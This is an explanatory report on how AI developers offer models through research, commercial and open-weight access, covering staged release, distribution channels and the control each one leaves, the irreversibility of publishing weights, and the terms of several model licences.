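# Tiered access to AI models: research, commercial and open access

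## What the access tiers are and how they differ

Tiered access means offering an AI model to different groups on different terms. A company can keep its model private, sell access to it, share it with selected scientists, publish it for anyone to copy, or combine several of these options. Its choice affects who can benefit from the model, who can misuse it, and how much the company can do when something goes wrong.

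A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Most users never have the weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which passes each request to a model on someone else's machines and returns the answer. The deployer is the organisation that makes a model available to users. It is often also the developer that trained the model, but a company can deploy a model it did not build.

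### Research, commercial and open access

Research access limits a model to approved researchers or to non-commercial study. The developer can set the limit by licence or by account. Google DeepMind uses a licence for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. It publishes the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone who wants them must log in, fill in a form and accept terms that permit only non-commercial use. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* also exclude residents of embargoed countries. Hugging Face processes requests immediately, which leaves little time to check who is asking. Before releasing the weights in January 2026, Google DeepMind offered the model only through a non-commercial API, which more than 3,000 scientists had used, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model*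 (2026).

Commercial access lets any eligible customer use a model through a product or API run by the deployer or a partner. For example, customers of the American company Anthropic can get answers from Claude Opus 5.5, but the company keeps the model's weights. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) gives the price of a Chinese rival as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and describes that as half the price of Opus 5.5.

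Open access means that anyone can download and run a model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one such "open-weight" model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active in any one inference.

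### Staged release, structured access and the gradient

The argument over who should have access to language models began in earnest with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the model, citing concerns about malicious use, and published a much smaller version. Researchers at the time normally shared their trained models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that academics in the field responded largely negatively, with many thinking the model was nothing special and suspecting that OpenAI wanted media attention.

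In May 2019, three months after that first refusal, OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sets out the schedule. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Performance tends to improve with size, so what OpenAI learned from a small version could inform its decision about the next. In the meantime, four universities and institutes had an early form of research access, studying the larger versions either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface.

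During the nine months of staged release, Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported with the final release that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain from the second version to the third made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own texts) to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of actual misuse, but this is limited evidence because the company was watching public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Staging gave OpenAI time to study the model but did not stop others from gaining the same capability, as students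 at two universities replicated GPT-2 in the meantime and one group published its version.

A staged release still ends with the weights in public. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed stopping short of that. Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, whereas earlier debate had treated it as information and asked which files to share. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and with which capabilities switched on. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the system to get rid of the use controls.

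Shevlane's best example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose output was often offensive. The researchers published the model without the code that produced text. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the model's full capabilities. No partial disclosure would have limited them to harmless uses. Published information also spreads, and nobody can take it back. Shevlane therefore preferred models that run in the cloud, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw a capability later. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users accessed through an API.

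One objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane replied that developers could hand access decisions to outside bodies, or governments could regulate them. That is a fair answer in principle, but someone would still have to set up the outside bodies or the regulation.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid the options out along a line with six levels:

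- fully closed, with no outside access;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, usually through a simple web interface;
- access through a cloud service or API;
- downloadable, which is where open-weight models fall;
- fully open, with the training data and other components published as well.

More open access makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control the risks. Solaiman treated gating, or deciding who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating is unreliable for downloads because recipients can pass the files on. Releasing a model in stages can fail in a similar way. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked within 12 days.

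Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warned that describing access as a spectrum can suggest that uses scale neatly with openness, which nobody has shown. They divided access into three dimensions: the aspect of the model on offer (such as its outputs or weights), the style of access (such as querying, inspecting or fine-tuning) and the group that receives it. These dimensions help describe AlphaGenome, which is close to the open end of the spectrum because it can be downloaded, but which drug companies are not allowed to use.

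### Release versus access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes release, which is whether a component of a system is available, from access, which is whether people can actually use it. For example, the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, are free to download but take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The easiest way to run them is on eight top-end data-centre processors, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for serving models. A university department without such a machine cannot run the model, even though Moonshot released it to everyone.

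Solaiman and colleagues divide access along three axes. **Resourcing** covers the hardware, storage and money needed to run a system. Their worked example is Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes of memory. Holding them takes 11 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The longest inputs the model accepts need another 123 gigabytes, which requires a twelfth processor. At about $25,000 each, the 12 processors cost $300,000, not including servers. Storing the weights at half the precision reduces the minimum to eight processors, or $200,000.

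**Technical usability** is whether people can operate the system once they have the resources. It depends on the interface, the API, the option to fine-tune, the licence, rules on age and region, and the skill required. **Utility** is whether the system's capabilities are useful to a particular person. It depends on which languages the system handles, whether it accepts images, how long an input it can read, and how good the documentation is. Llama 3.1 supported eight languages, while DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, supported dozens, a difference that could matter more to a Swahili speaker than anything in the licence.

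The paper compared these two models with two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four looked almost identical on usability. All had a chat interface, an API and a customised licence, and all allowed fine-tuning. The open models were not reliably cheaper to use. In early 2025, Llama 3.1 cost $5 per million input tokens through an outside host, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3. The open and closed models differed most clearly in hosting. Buyers of the closed models could not run them on their own machines and did not have to pay for hardware.

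Access in this sense also allows a system to reach large numbers of people. Solaiman and colleagues argue that as more people can reach a model, more can benefit from it and more might misuse it. For example, an interface that requires no programming helps both biologists and fraudsters. Scale also changes the deployer's ability to intervene. A deployer that hosts the model can block accounts and limit the rate of requests, but every new market brings more traffic and more languages to monitor. When users run downloaded weights on their own machines, the deployer cannot see what they do. These arguments describe mechanisms, and the paper does not measure how fast benefit and misuse grow, so it cannot settle whether opening a given model more widely is worthwhile.

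### Benefit, misuse and intervention in each tier

| Tier | Who can benefit | Who can misuse the model | How the deployer can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research access | Approved researchers, or anyone whose work fits the non-commercial terms | Anyone admitted, and anyone to whom they pass files or logins | Close accounts where it hosts the model; enforce the licence where researchers hold the weights |
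| Commercial access | Any eligible customer, with no need for special hardware | Customers who get past the safeguards, and anyone using stolen credentials | Monitor, refuse or limit requests, change the safeguards, block users |
| Open access | Anyone with the hardware and skill, or with an account at a company that hosts the weights | The same people, who can also strip out the safeguards | Mostly before release; afterwards it can remove its own copies but cannot recall anyone else's |

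The tiers differ most in the last column, as figures from Moonshot AI illustrate. Its *Kimi K3*, the technical summary released with the model's weights, reports a test of 80 coding tasks, some of them related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and triggered a fallback on 13 others, in which the deployer hands a flagged request to a less capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Both deployers intervened in a customer's work, although the customer was only running a benchmark. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own machines has no deployer to intervene.

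Moonshot therefore had to intervene before releasing K3.1 Pro, and it did so by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material reduced the model's hacking skill somewhat but still left it far more capable than K3, and Moonshot cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

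### Where the tiers overlap

One model can belong to more than one tier. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in the company's apps and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November. The model was only commercial for about two weeks, and since then it has been both commercial and open. Moonshot therefore has less control even over its own customers, because a user it blocks can switch to the public weights. That user doesn't need eight processors to run the model, since other companies can host it. When Moonshot released the weights of the earlier K3, Willison found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

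Research and commercial access also overlap. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, as a research preview, and asks on its *Request access* form that an applicant's organisation do legitimate scientific research. Yet its customers include businesses that do research, such as the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Google separates research and commercial users by price and channel. The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (2026) reported that Google's AlphaGenome Atlas, a collection of ready-made predictions from the AlphaGenome model, is free for academic use and on its way to Google Cloud for everyone else. A deployer can also serve one set of weights under several permissions, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

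Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose moving much of this control from developers to regulators or safety institutes, which would sort systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work according to capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. Open weights would suit the learning tier. Developers could still sell frontier models through an API, but nobody could do as Moonshot did and also offer the weights for download. They want an international standards body to publish the criteria, but a national regulator can bind only the developers in its jurisdiction, and people anywhere can download weights that a developer publishes elsewhere.

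## Distribution channels and the control each one leaves

A distribution channel is the route by which a model reaches its users. Channels differ in who runs the model, who sees the traffic (the requests and answers) and who can switch the model off. A developer that runs its own model has seven main controls. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen the traffic with a safety classifier (a smaller AI system), limit how many requests a customer sends, log the traffic, suspend an account, patch a weakness or withdraw the model. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so anyone who receives the weights receives it too. The other six controls depend on the machines and accounts around the model, so they belong to whoever runs those.

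### Apps, APIs and fine-tuning on the developer's machines

A developer has the most control in its own app. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude itself, keeps a record of conversations in its consumer apps and can close a user's account. An API gives the developer the same powers over its direct customers, but other people use the model through those customers' software. If a company's chatbot starts writing scam emails, the developer can cut off the company, though it may not know which of the company's users asked for them. Solaiman and colleagues also point to the theft of API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. If the developer suspends an account because a thief is using its key, it cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

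Some customers can negotiate for a provider to keep no log of their use. Anthropic has let some organisations use Claude with "zero data retention", which means it keeps neither their prompts nor the answers. In June 2026 it stopped offering this by default for its most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden request repeatedly until the model answers it. The company has since designed a compromise with more than 100 customers in banking, healthcare and other industries. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme that keeps the records used to detect misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls.

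Anthropic had to use the last of these controls, withdrawal, on 12 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time it received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer. A developer that had published the weights could not have complied. Customers lost both models through no fault of their own, which is a risk of relying on a model that someone else controls. Solaiman and colleagues list guaranteed access to one unchanging version among the benefits of running a model locally.

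Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy without receiving its weights. The developer still runs the model, sees the traffic and can delete the copy. However, the extra training can weaken the model's refusals, even when the customer means no harm. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report in *Beyond the Binary* that standard tests often miss this accidental damage. The developer therefore has to rely more on filters, which fine-tuning does not change because they are separate from the model. Amazon Web Services says it may run its classifiers on models that customers fine-tune on its cloud.

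### Resale through a cloud company

AWS sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. Each developer delivers a model to AWS, which runs it in accounts the developer cannot enter. AWS therefore controls the traffic to the model and can turn access on or off.

Which traffic AWS keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, though some customers are temporarily exempt, and AWS staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. AWS does not share these records with the developers. It can suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions. AWS's *Data retention* states that customers using older Claude models can still choose a mode in which AWS stores nothing and passes nothing on.

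According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 when it launched had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic. Model developers had never seen Bedrock traffic before, and the guarantee that they wouldn't had helped the service pass many companies' legal and security reviews. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that the change removed Bedrock's main value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers.

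Under Anthropic's current policy, the records of Bedrock customers stay with AWS and those of Google Cloud customers stay with Google. Anthropic handles the records from a third service, Claude Platform on AWS. This protects customers' privacy but weakens Anthropic's case for keeping records, which is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker who spread requests over all three services would leave records with three companies, and none of them would see the whole pattern unless they shared those records.

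A developer can still withdraw a model from this channel, but it has to ask the cloud provider to do so. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to the two Claude models, which AWS had begun offering three days earlier.

### Copies on other people's machines

Some customers want to run a model in their own data centre or on an isolated network. They can then see the traffic and switch the model off. The developer knows who has the copy and has a contract with them, but may have no technical control over the model. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reported on a court filing about the Pentagon's use of Claude, in which Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot monitor, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them.

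This statement helped Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon had accused the company of meddling in how the military uses its technology. It also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, since the company says it could not see violations on these systems.

A gated download goes to people who have applied for the weights and met the developer's conditions. Each recipient runs their own copy, sees its traffic and decides when to switch it off. The developer can turn down new applicants but has to trust the people it has already approved. One careless or dishonest recipient can make the model public, as happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023.

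The developer does not screen who gets an open download, and anyone with the hardware can run the model unobserved. Developers advertise this as a benefit. When Amazon introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it said that, according to its customers, open weights put them in control of their AI (Amazon, 2026). *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock or download it from Hugging Face. As with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a customer whom Amazon suspends can switch to the download.

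The table shows who controls each lever in each channel.

| Lever | Developer's app or API | Fine-tuning through an API | Cloud resale | Customer's machines | Gated download | Open download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Developer | Developer, though the customer's training can weaken refusals | Developer | Developer, until the customer retrains the model | Developer, until a recipient retrains the model | Developer, until anyone retrains the model |
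| Filter | Developer | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Recipient | Whoever runs the copy |
| Limit the rate | Developer | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Recipient | Whoever runs the copy |
| Log | Developer, unless it has agreed not to | Developer, unless it has agreed not to | Cloud company; developer only by agreement | Customer | Recipient | Whoever runs the copy |
| Suspend an account | Developer | Developer | Cloud company | Customer | Developer can only refuse new downloads | Only a host, for its own customers |
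| Patch | Developer | Developer | Developer supplies the patch, cloud company installs it | Developer supplies the patch, customer installs it | Recipient decides whether to update | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to update |
| Withdraw | Developer | Developer | Cloud company, at the developer's request | Customer | Each recipient, for one copy | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy alone |

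### Why nobody can undo the publication of weights

A developer that wants to withdraw a model can delete its own files and ask Hugging Face to delist the model. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded, which they can share by other means. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral AI released this model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. No central site holds the file, so there is no host to ask to remove it.

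Takedown requests may work better against very large models. NTIA pointed out that people usually run these in commercial data centres, which a government or developer can find and contact. Kimi K3 is such a model, so pressure on cloud companies might reduce its use considerably, at least in countries where those companies cooperate. This would not recall the model or affect smaller models that fit on a personal computer.

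Companies that host open models have most of the controls in the table, but they apply their own rules. AWS, for instance, exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention rule it applies to OpenAI's closed models. AWS does not give a reason, but there would be little point in monitoring users closely when those a host blocks can get the same model elsewhere, including from its competitors.

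Whoever has the weights can also retrain the model. Models learn to refuse requests by training on examples, and further training on different examples can remove this behavior at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. Filters are even easier to avoid, because anyone who runs the model locally can leave them out. Toh and Jain add that people can combine the model with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass on the result. None of this requires the developer's help, and the developer may never find out about it.

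OpenAI tested how its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b would stand up to tampering before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to misuse. On this measure, the release would provide nearly the same capability as the closed model, without the controls of a hosted service. However, a knowledge test does not show that a user could cause harm with that knowledge.

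Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining, but it is hard to tell how well they work. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so their results could not be compared. To address this, *TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. Until developers use a common test, a claim that one model resists tampering is weak grounds for publishing that model. Özcan and colleagues describe other methods, including encrypting the weights so that only authorised users can modify them and making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but consider them all to be at an early stage.

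A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing the model's refusals then exposes less of this material. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, this standard is modest. An open model could come close to the best closed one and still meet it, even though Moonshot, unlike the closed model's developer, cannot block attackers.

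Developers can try to trace their models after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for identifying the original model behind a modified version, and for marking the weights so that investigators can recognise even an altered copy. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many modified versions are also visible on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These methods help when people share their versions, but they reveal little about models retrained privately and never published. Identifying a copy also does not stop anyone from using it.

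### Conditions for publishing weights

One objection to restricting open weights is that a rival may already have published a similar model. Withholding another one would then prevent little misuse, and the public would lose the benefits. The benefits Toh and Jain list include private use, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. OpenAI's results from 2025 give the objection some support, because DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b on the same biological questions.

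In 2024, after President Biden had ordered a study of open weights and the agency had received 332 public comments, NTIA compared three policies. These were restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It judged each by marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It also largely accepted the objection that if other capable countries did not restrict weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did, and investment and talent might move abroad.

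NTIA partly answered the objection with what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, before anyone has published the capability, so the objection is weak at first and grows stronger as rivals catch up. A government that monitored closed models could see which capabilities were coming to open models and prepare for them.

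The plan depended on a capacity to monitor and respond that NTIA admitted the government mostly lacked. NTIA also recognised that evidence of danger might emerge only after a model was public. There is also little time to prepare, since *TamperBench* puts the lag at only several months. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, so NTIA's report is now more useful for its reasoning than as a guide to American policy.

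Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods. A developer might make a "safety case", a structured argument that sets out specific claims about a model and the evidence for each. Most models could remain open. A model that exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science would go only to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users who agree to protect it. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which they could not take the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

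Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers need common standards, because one company's caution achieves little when another publishes a comparable model with few checks. Their example is from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability.

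This answers the objection only if the rival adopts the standards. Özcan and colleagues concede that current safety commitments are voluntary and that national institutes have different priorities. A better reply, also found in their example, is that general benchmarks do not measure the specific danger that worried Anthropic. A rival's model can be better at mathematics and coding and still be less help to someone making a weapon. A developer that wants to publish because "it is already out there" should have to show that the particular dangerous capability is already available.

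Restrictions could instead track how hard a decision is to reverse. Launching a model through an API would require less evidence of safety than publishing its weights, because the developer can correct a mistake only after an API launch. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 on the day it received the order. If it had published the weights, finding a problem would have been useful only before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* likewise gives irreversibility as the reason that everything a developer does before release matters more. By this argument, developers should be most cautious when a model is both dangerous and impossible to recall. Not every powerful model would have to stay closed, since releasing a harmless one does no damage even if the release is irreversible.

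A rival's release also weakens this argument, since someone has already taken the irreversible step. But the argument still has some force, because the second model may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and its release cannot be reversed either. Developers may also use one another's releases as an excuse. If each publishes a model slightly more capable than the last, the total risk keeps growing, but developers who compare a new model only with its nearest rival will see just a small addition each time.

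Delaying the release of a model's weights can be worthwhile even if a rival is certain to catch up. A developer can offer the model through an API for a few months, let security teams use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software, and then publish the weights. The staged release of GPT-2 followed similar logic, though the extra time helps only if defenders use it. Once a dangerous capability is public, the remaining controls have to lie outside the model. NTIA suggested restricting the physical materials needed to make a dangerous object, which suppliers can refuse to sell whichever model the buyer used.

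## Licence terms: what they permit and whether they can be enforced

Once outsiders have a model's weights, the licence is nearly the only control the developer has left. A licence is a written permission that sets out who may use the model, for what purposes, and on what conditions they may pass it on. It has no technical effect, so it depends on users choosing to follow it, a site such as Hugging Face acting on a complaint, or a court enforcing it.

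### The main kinds of licence

The narrowest licences permit only research or other non-commercial use. AlphaGenome has a licence of this kind, as do some of Mistral AI's models. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), nobody may supply these Mistral models commercially without a separate licence, however small the business. Several developers release permissively licensed and restricted versions of the same model family on the same day, so users have to check the licence of the exact file they download.

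Community licences let businesses use a model under certain conditions, such as a limit on company size or rules of conduct. Some also exclude whole regions. Meta popularised this type of licence with Llama 2 in July 2023.

Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, are open to users of any size but ban specific harmful uses. Anyone who redistributes the model must apply the same bans. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted the bans into 22 clauses and found that almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some licences add other restrictions. SIL International, which publishes language models for indigenous languages, restricted commercial use to protect the communities that speak them.

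RAILs' share of model licences has fallen. In January 2024 they covered 24.0% of the 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, largely because the popular image generator Stable Diffusion used one. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) put their share at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences.

Most of those open-source licences are permissive, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use the model, including the developer's competitors. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the developer's patents and requires people to mark the files they change. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API on its cloud did not cover the gpt-oss models, so any cloud company could offer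 them.

### Terms of service for API customers

API customers agree to terms of service instead of a model licence. The *Service Terms of Use* of Thinking Machines, an American AI company, are typical. Customers must follow an acceptable use policy and are responsible for anyone they let use the service. The company may monitor use of the service but does not promise to. A separate clause covers the company's downloadable weights.

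The prohibitions can resemble those in a community licence, but the company can enforce them by closing an account, without going to court.

The contract that covers a model can depend on how people access it. According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, people who download Amazon's Ergo accept its open-weight licence, while people who use it through Bedrock come under AWS's ordinary customer agreement. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that customers who use other developers' models on Bedrock may have to accept the seller's terms as well as Amazon's.

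API terms also commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. One reason, according to *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026), is that a lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single answer than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback, and contracts determine who keeps that learning. Open-weight licences are often looser on this point. Ergo's licence, for example, has no rule on using Ergo's outputs to train other models.

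### Four licences compared

Llama 2's licence set the pattern for limits on the size of licensees. If a company's products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release, it had to ask Meta for permission to use the model, which Meta could refuse. Meta fixed the count at the release date, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million kept its licence. The clause affected only a handful of companies, several of them Meta's direct competitors.

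Newer licences set the limit much lower and often measure revenue instead. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which Willison quotes. The paragraph required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". A year later Moonshot kept this rule for K3 and added a second one for companies that sell access to models. The developer site besthub.dev reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, calls the licence of its M2.7 model "MIT-style" but requires written permission for any commercial use.

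The table compares four licences, ordered from the oldest model to the newest. The Kimi column describes the licence for K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a separate licence, so the column is only a guide to the company's approach for K3.1 Pro.

| | Llama 3.1 (2024) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Amazon Ergo (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
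| Size limit | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release need Meta's permission | None | Companies that sell hosted models and earn over $20 million in 12 months need an agreement | Companies that earn over $20 million in 12 months need an agreement to sell hosted access to Ergo |
| Banned uses | A long list, including weapons and fraud | None | Illegal use | A long list, including fraud and cyberattacks |
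| Modified versions | Allowed; the name must begin with "Llama" | Allowed; people must mark changed files | Allowed; copies must carry the notice | Allowed, even for sale; copies must carry the licence |
| Credit to the developer | "Built with Llama" | Keep existing notices | Large products must display "Kimi K3" | None |

The Kimi K3 and Ergo licences both set a revenue limit of $20 million, which counts the whole corporate group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to the model. Under Ergo's licence, a cloud company above the limit needs an agreement to sell hosted access to Ergo, but can build Ergo into its own products without one. The K3 licence is stricter. If a group above the limit sells hosted access to any language model, it needs an agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 "for any commercial purpose". Its staff can still use K3 internally, and it can buy access from Moonshot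 or a certified partner.

The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it. The threshold seems to be set low in order to cover these companies. Without the clause, they could sell access to a model that Moonshot paid to train without paying Moonshot anything. A small business using K3 in its own app isn't competing with Moonshot in this way and owes nothing.

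The two licences also set different rules for conduct. Moonshot requires only that users obey the law. Amazon has a full acceptable use policy, described in KIberblick's German guide to the licence, *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Anyone who uses Ergo in decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, test the system and inform the people who use it. Amazon adds that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A company that builds a product for such a use bears the risk alone.

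Amazon also forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards deliberately, but lets them fine-tune safety behaviour for purposes such as content moderation, which requires a model to read offensive material. KBY Technologies doubts that anyone could check which of the two a private user was doing. Versions with the safeguards removed were on Hugging Face within a day of Ergo's release, according to KIberblick, and anyone who uses them breaches the licence.

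Licences also differ in how they can end. Meta can terminate the Llama licence of someone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the model. The K3 licence has no termination clause. Apache 2.0 makes its copyright permission irrevocable, so a developer cannot later withdraw it from existing users. Users do lose the patent rights it grants if they sue anyone for patent infringement over the software.

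Short licences leave some cases unclear. On a mailing list for open-source licensing, Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked how Kimi K2's display rule would apply to someone who used the model only to clean a dataset and then trained another model on that data. It was also unclear how to count monthly users when a licensee can pass the rights on to others. The case of Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, is simpler. It built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5 (Digital Applied, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). Composer is plainly a modified Kimi, so the only open question is whether Cursor's users or revenue exceed the limits. In one of its licences, MiniMax removed some of the doubt about which models are covered by including any model that someone trains or improves with its own, and it requires the new model's name to begin with "MiniMax".

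### What three users could do with the same model

Suppose a university group, a ten-person start-up and a firm with a billion users all want the same model. The group plans to study it and publish a fine-tuned version. The start-up will build it into an app that earns $2 million a year. The large firm will add it to a messaging service and also has a cloud business that sells access to other companies' models.

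Under a research-only licence, the university group can go ahead, although it may have to put the same limits on its own version. Neither company can launch its product. MiniMax M2.7's terms have the same effect, except that the companies can ask MiniMax for permission.

If the model is Llama 3.1, the group and the start-up can both proceed. The group has to put "Llama" at the start of its model's name, and the start-up has to display "Built with Llama". The large firm must ask Meta for a licence, and Meta may well see it as a rival.

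Under the Kimi K3 licence, the group and the start-up need only keep the copyright notice and obey the law. The large firm needs Moonshot's agreement even to use K3 in its messaging service, because it also has a separate cloud business. If it sold that business, it could add K3 to the messaging service without an agreement, provided it displayed the name "Kimi K3".

Ergo's licence lets all three go ahead with their plans, subject to the conduct rules. The large firm would need an agreement only if it also wanted to sell Ergo through its cloud. A RAIL also allows all three plans if none involves a banned use, but each user must pass the bans on. Apache 2.0 lets all three do whatever they like with the model, and the large firm could sell access to it in competition with its developer.

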